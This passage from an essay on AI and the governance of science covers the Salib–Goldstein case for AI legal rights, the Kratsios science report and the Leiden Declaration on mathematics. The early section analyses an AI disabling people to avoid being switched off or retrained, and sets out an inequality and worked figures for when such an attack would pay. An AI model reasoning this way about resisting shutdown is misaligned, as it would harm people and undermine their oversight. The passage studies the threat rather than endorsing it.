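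This would work as long as the machines could not easily strip people of legal protection. Stronger groups have often done that to weaker ones. In the 1830s, American courts reliably upheld contracts between settlers while the Cherokee lost their land. Property may also become less important. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which kept its estates during the industrial revolution but lost power to factory owners.

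The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that AIs should have legal rights. People could switch off or retrain an AI that has goals of its own, so it has a reason to disable them first, and people who foresee this have a reason to act even sooner. Salib and Goldstein would let such AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Both sides could then profit from trade, and a side that attacked would lose the profits from future trade.

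An attack doesn't pay if

g/r > S − C

Here g is what the AI gains each year from trading with people, and r is the rate at which it discounts the future. S is the value of what it could seize, and C is what it would lose in the attack. Suppose S is 100, C is 20 and r is 5%. If trade brings in 5 a year, it is worth 5/0.05, or 100, which is more than the 80 the AI would gain by attacking. If trade brings in only 1 a year, it is worth 20, and the AI would gain more by attacking.

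These figures are invented, but they show that the proposal is strongest while people still have something to sell. As machines improve, the wage ceiling lowers what they need to pay for human work, and g shrinks too. Peace would then depend on C, and so on whether other machines or human governments would punish an attack.

The proposal also conflicts directly with a measure in *Gradual Disempowerment* that would restrict AI ownership of assets. An AI that can own property has less reason to fight, but it can outbid people for land. The better choice depends on which danger comes first. The case for rights is strong if AIs with their own goals could soon do serious violence, but if AIs mostly do as their owners say, property rights would reduce human influence for little benefit.

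### Who controls the means of science

A scientific community governs itself only as far as it controls its funding, its training, its journals and the machines it uses. Human scientists in Chiang's story have little besides a journal. Real scientists have more, but much of it depends on what other people want from them. Governments pay for research mostly because they want cures, weapons and economic growth, and universities train researchers partly because employers want them.

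Companies already fund most research in the United States. *Science: A New Golden Age* (Kratsios, 2026), a White House report by the president's science adviser, puts their research spending at around $700 billion a year, more than three times what the government and higher education spend together. The report recommends that the research system "prioritize the individual scientist over legacy institutions", with more fellowships that researchers can take from place to place, faster grants and money for new kinds of laboratory.

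Kratsios's argument is mostly about bureaucracy. He says that scientists spend nearly half their federally funded research time on paperwork, and that the government added at least 270 requirements to its grants between 1991 and January 2025. He thinks institutions built for the last century will slow AI down. He wants "AI-native" institutions with faster publication, and a national programme to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade. Machines could meet much of that target with few people taking part.

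Physics World's *Critics deride US administration's golden age of science report* quotes the policy scholar Shobita Parthasarathy, who thinks the report's aim is to destroy universities. *White House Calls for Science Funding Shake-Up* (McKenzie, 2026) describes the plan as moving money from elite universities to researchers with big ideas. The report calls universities essential for training scientists and stresses the tacit knowledge that mentors pass on, so "destroy" seems too strong. It also proposes rewarding people who check other scientists' results, which would help human science if the money went to people.

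Individual scientists, however well funded, can't do everything that institutions do for them. A physicist with a portable grant can't run a degree course, keep a journal going for fifty years or bargain with an AI company over access to its best model. If money moves away from universities before anything else can do these jobs, the scientific community may become weaker even though individual scientists have more freedom.

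Scientists are already weakest in their access to machines. OpenAI wrote its 722 mathematical manuscripts with a model that nobody outside the company could use. Mathematicians could read the results but not ask the model their own questions. The test Heidari and Mohseni propose for handing research tasks to AI assumes that scientists make the decision, but in this case they did not.

### The Leiden Declaration

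Mathematicians have made the most organised attempt to keep control of their subject. In September 2025 about 60 people from ten countries met at Leiden University to discuss the mechanisation of mathematics. A working group then wrote the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), dated 2 June. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed. It begins with five values:

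1. Proofs give certainty and also show why a result is true.
2. Every result has authors who take the credit and answer for its correctness.
3. Anyone can check an argument, in principle, without secret knowledge or private equipment.
4. Mathematicians judge work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance.
5. Mathematical communities build up understanding and judgment, and choose for themselves what to study.

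The declaration also lists five threats. AI produces arguments that look right but aren't, and reviewers can't keep up. Models use published work without crediting its authors. Employers and funders may start to reward the use of AI for its own sake, which hurts people who have no access to it or object to the companies that control it. Companies announce results in press releases and blog posts before other mathematicians can assess them. Finally, companies may draw research towards questions that suit their machines, and universities short of money may accept unequal terms.

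Mathematicians should disclose which tools they use, stay responsible for errors and never name an AI as an author. Mathematical societies should write common publishing rules and insist on peer-reviewed publication. They should also support laboratories independent of industry and provide legal help for members who deal with companies. Governments should regulate AI companies and pay for public computing. Companies should follow the standards mathematicians expect of one another and let their employees speak openly.

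Some of this is already out of date. In November, volunteers confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis much faster than any journal could have. Anyone could run their checks on an ordinary copy of the code, so the proof meets the third value, at least for checking. It does badly on the first because nobody can yet explain why the result is true. Peer review may therefore matter less for catching errors and more for making authors explain their results.

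### What a declaration can enforce

Mathematicians can enforce the declaration on one another. Editors can refuse a paper that names an AI as an author, and hiring committees can ignore results announced only in a press release. Disclosure is harder to enforce because a mathematician can use AI in private and not report it.

Mathematicians can't enforce the declaration on companies. They have a role in universities and public policy, but the declaration acknowledges that they have "no comparable role" in corporate decisions. They could refuse to work for companies that ignore the declaration, but an individual who turns down a well-paid job mostly leaves it for someone else. A boycott would work only if nearly everyone with the skills the companies want joined it, and the declaration says that some mathematicians have found the offers attractive.

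Biologists faced a similar problem in 1974, when a group of them asked colleagues to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species. They could not enforce the pause. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations of a later meeting at Asilomar, California, into rules for everyone it funded. Companies were free to ignore the rules, though most followed them.

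The American government can direct the scientists it pays. According to the White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026), a memo issued with the report gives federal agencies specific directives to carry out its recommendations. A university that disagrees risks losing money. AI companies don't depend on research grants, and one that disagrees with the Leiden Declaration risks only some bad publicity. To direct these companies, a government would need some other hold over them, such as licences or public contracts.

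For now, companies have reason to want mathematicians' goodwill. Anthropic could have done its own checks of the Riemann proof, but people believed the result sooner because outsiders checked it. Competition between companies also helps mathematicians, who can take their problems and praise elsewhere if they dislike one company's terms, much as Siam dealt with both Britain and France.

This bargaining power may not last. The declaration explains that computers can generate problems and check the proofs automatically, giving companies endless training material without human help. Māori outnumbered settlers by about forty to one when their chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi. The treaty failed to protect them once that changed, but judges could still apply its words in the 1980s. Mathematicians who want university access to the best models, or public computers of their own, would do well to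 have these written into contracts and statutes while companies still need something from them.
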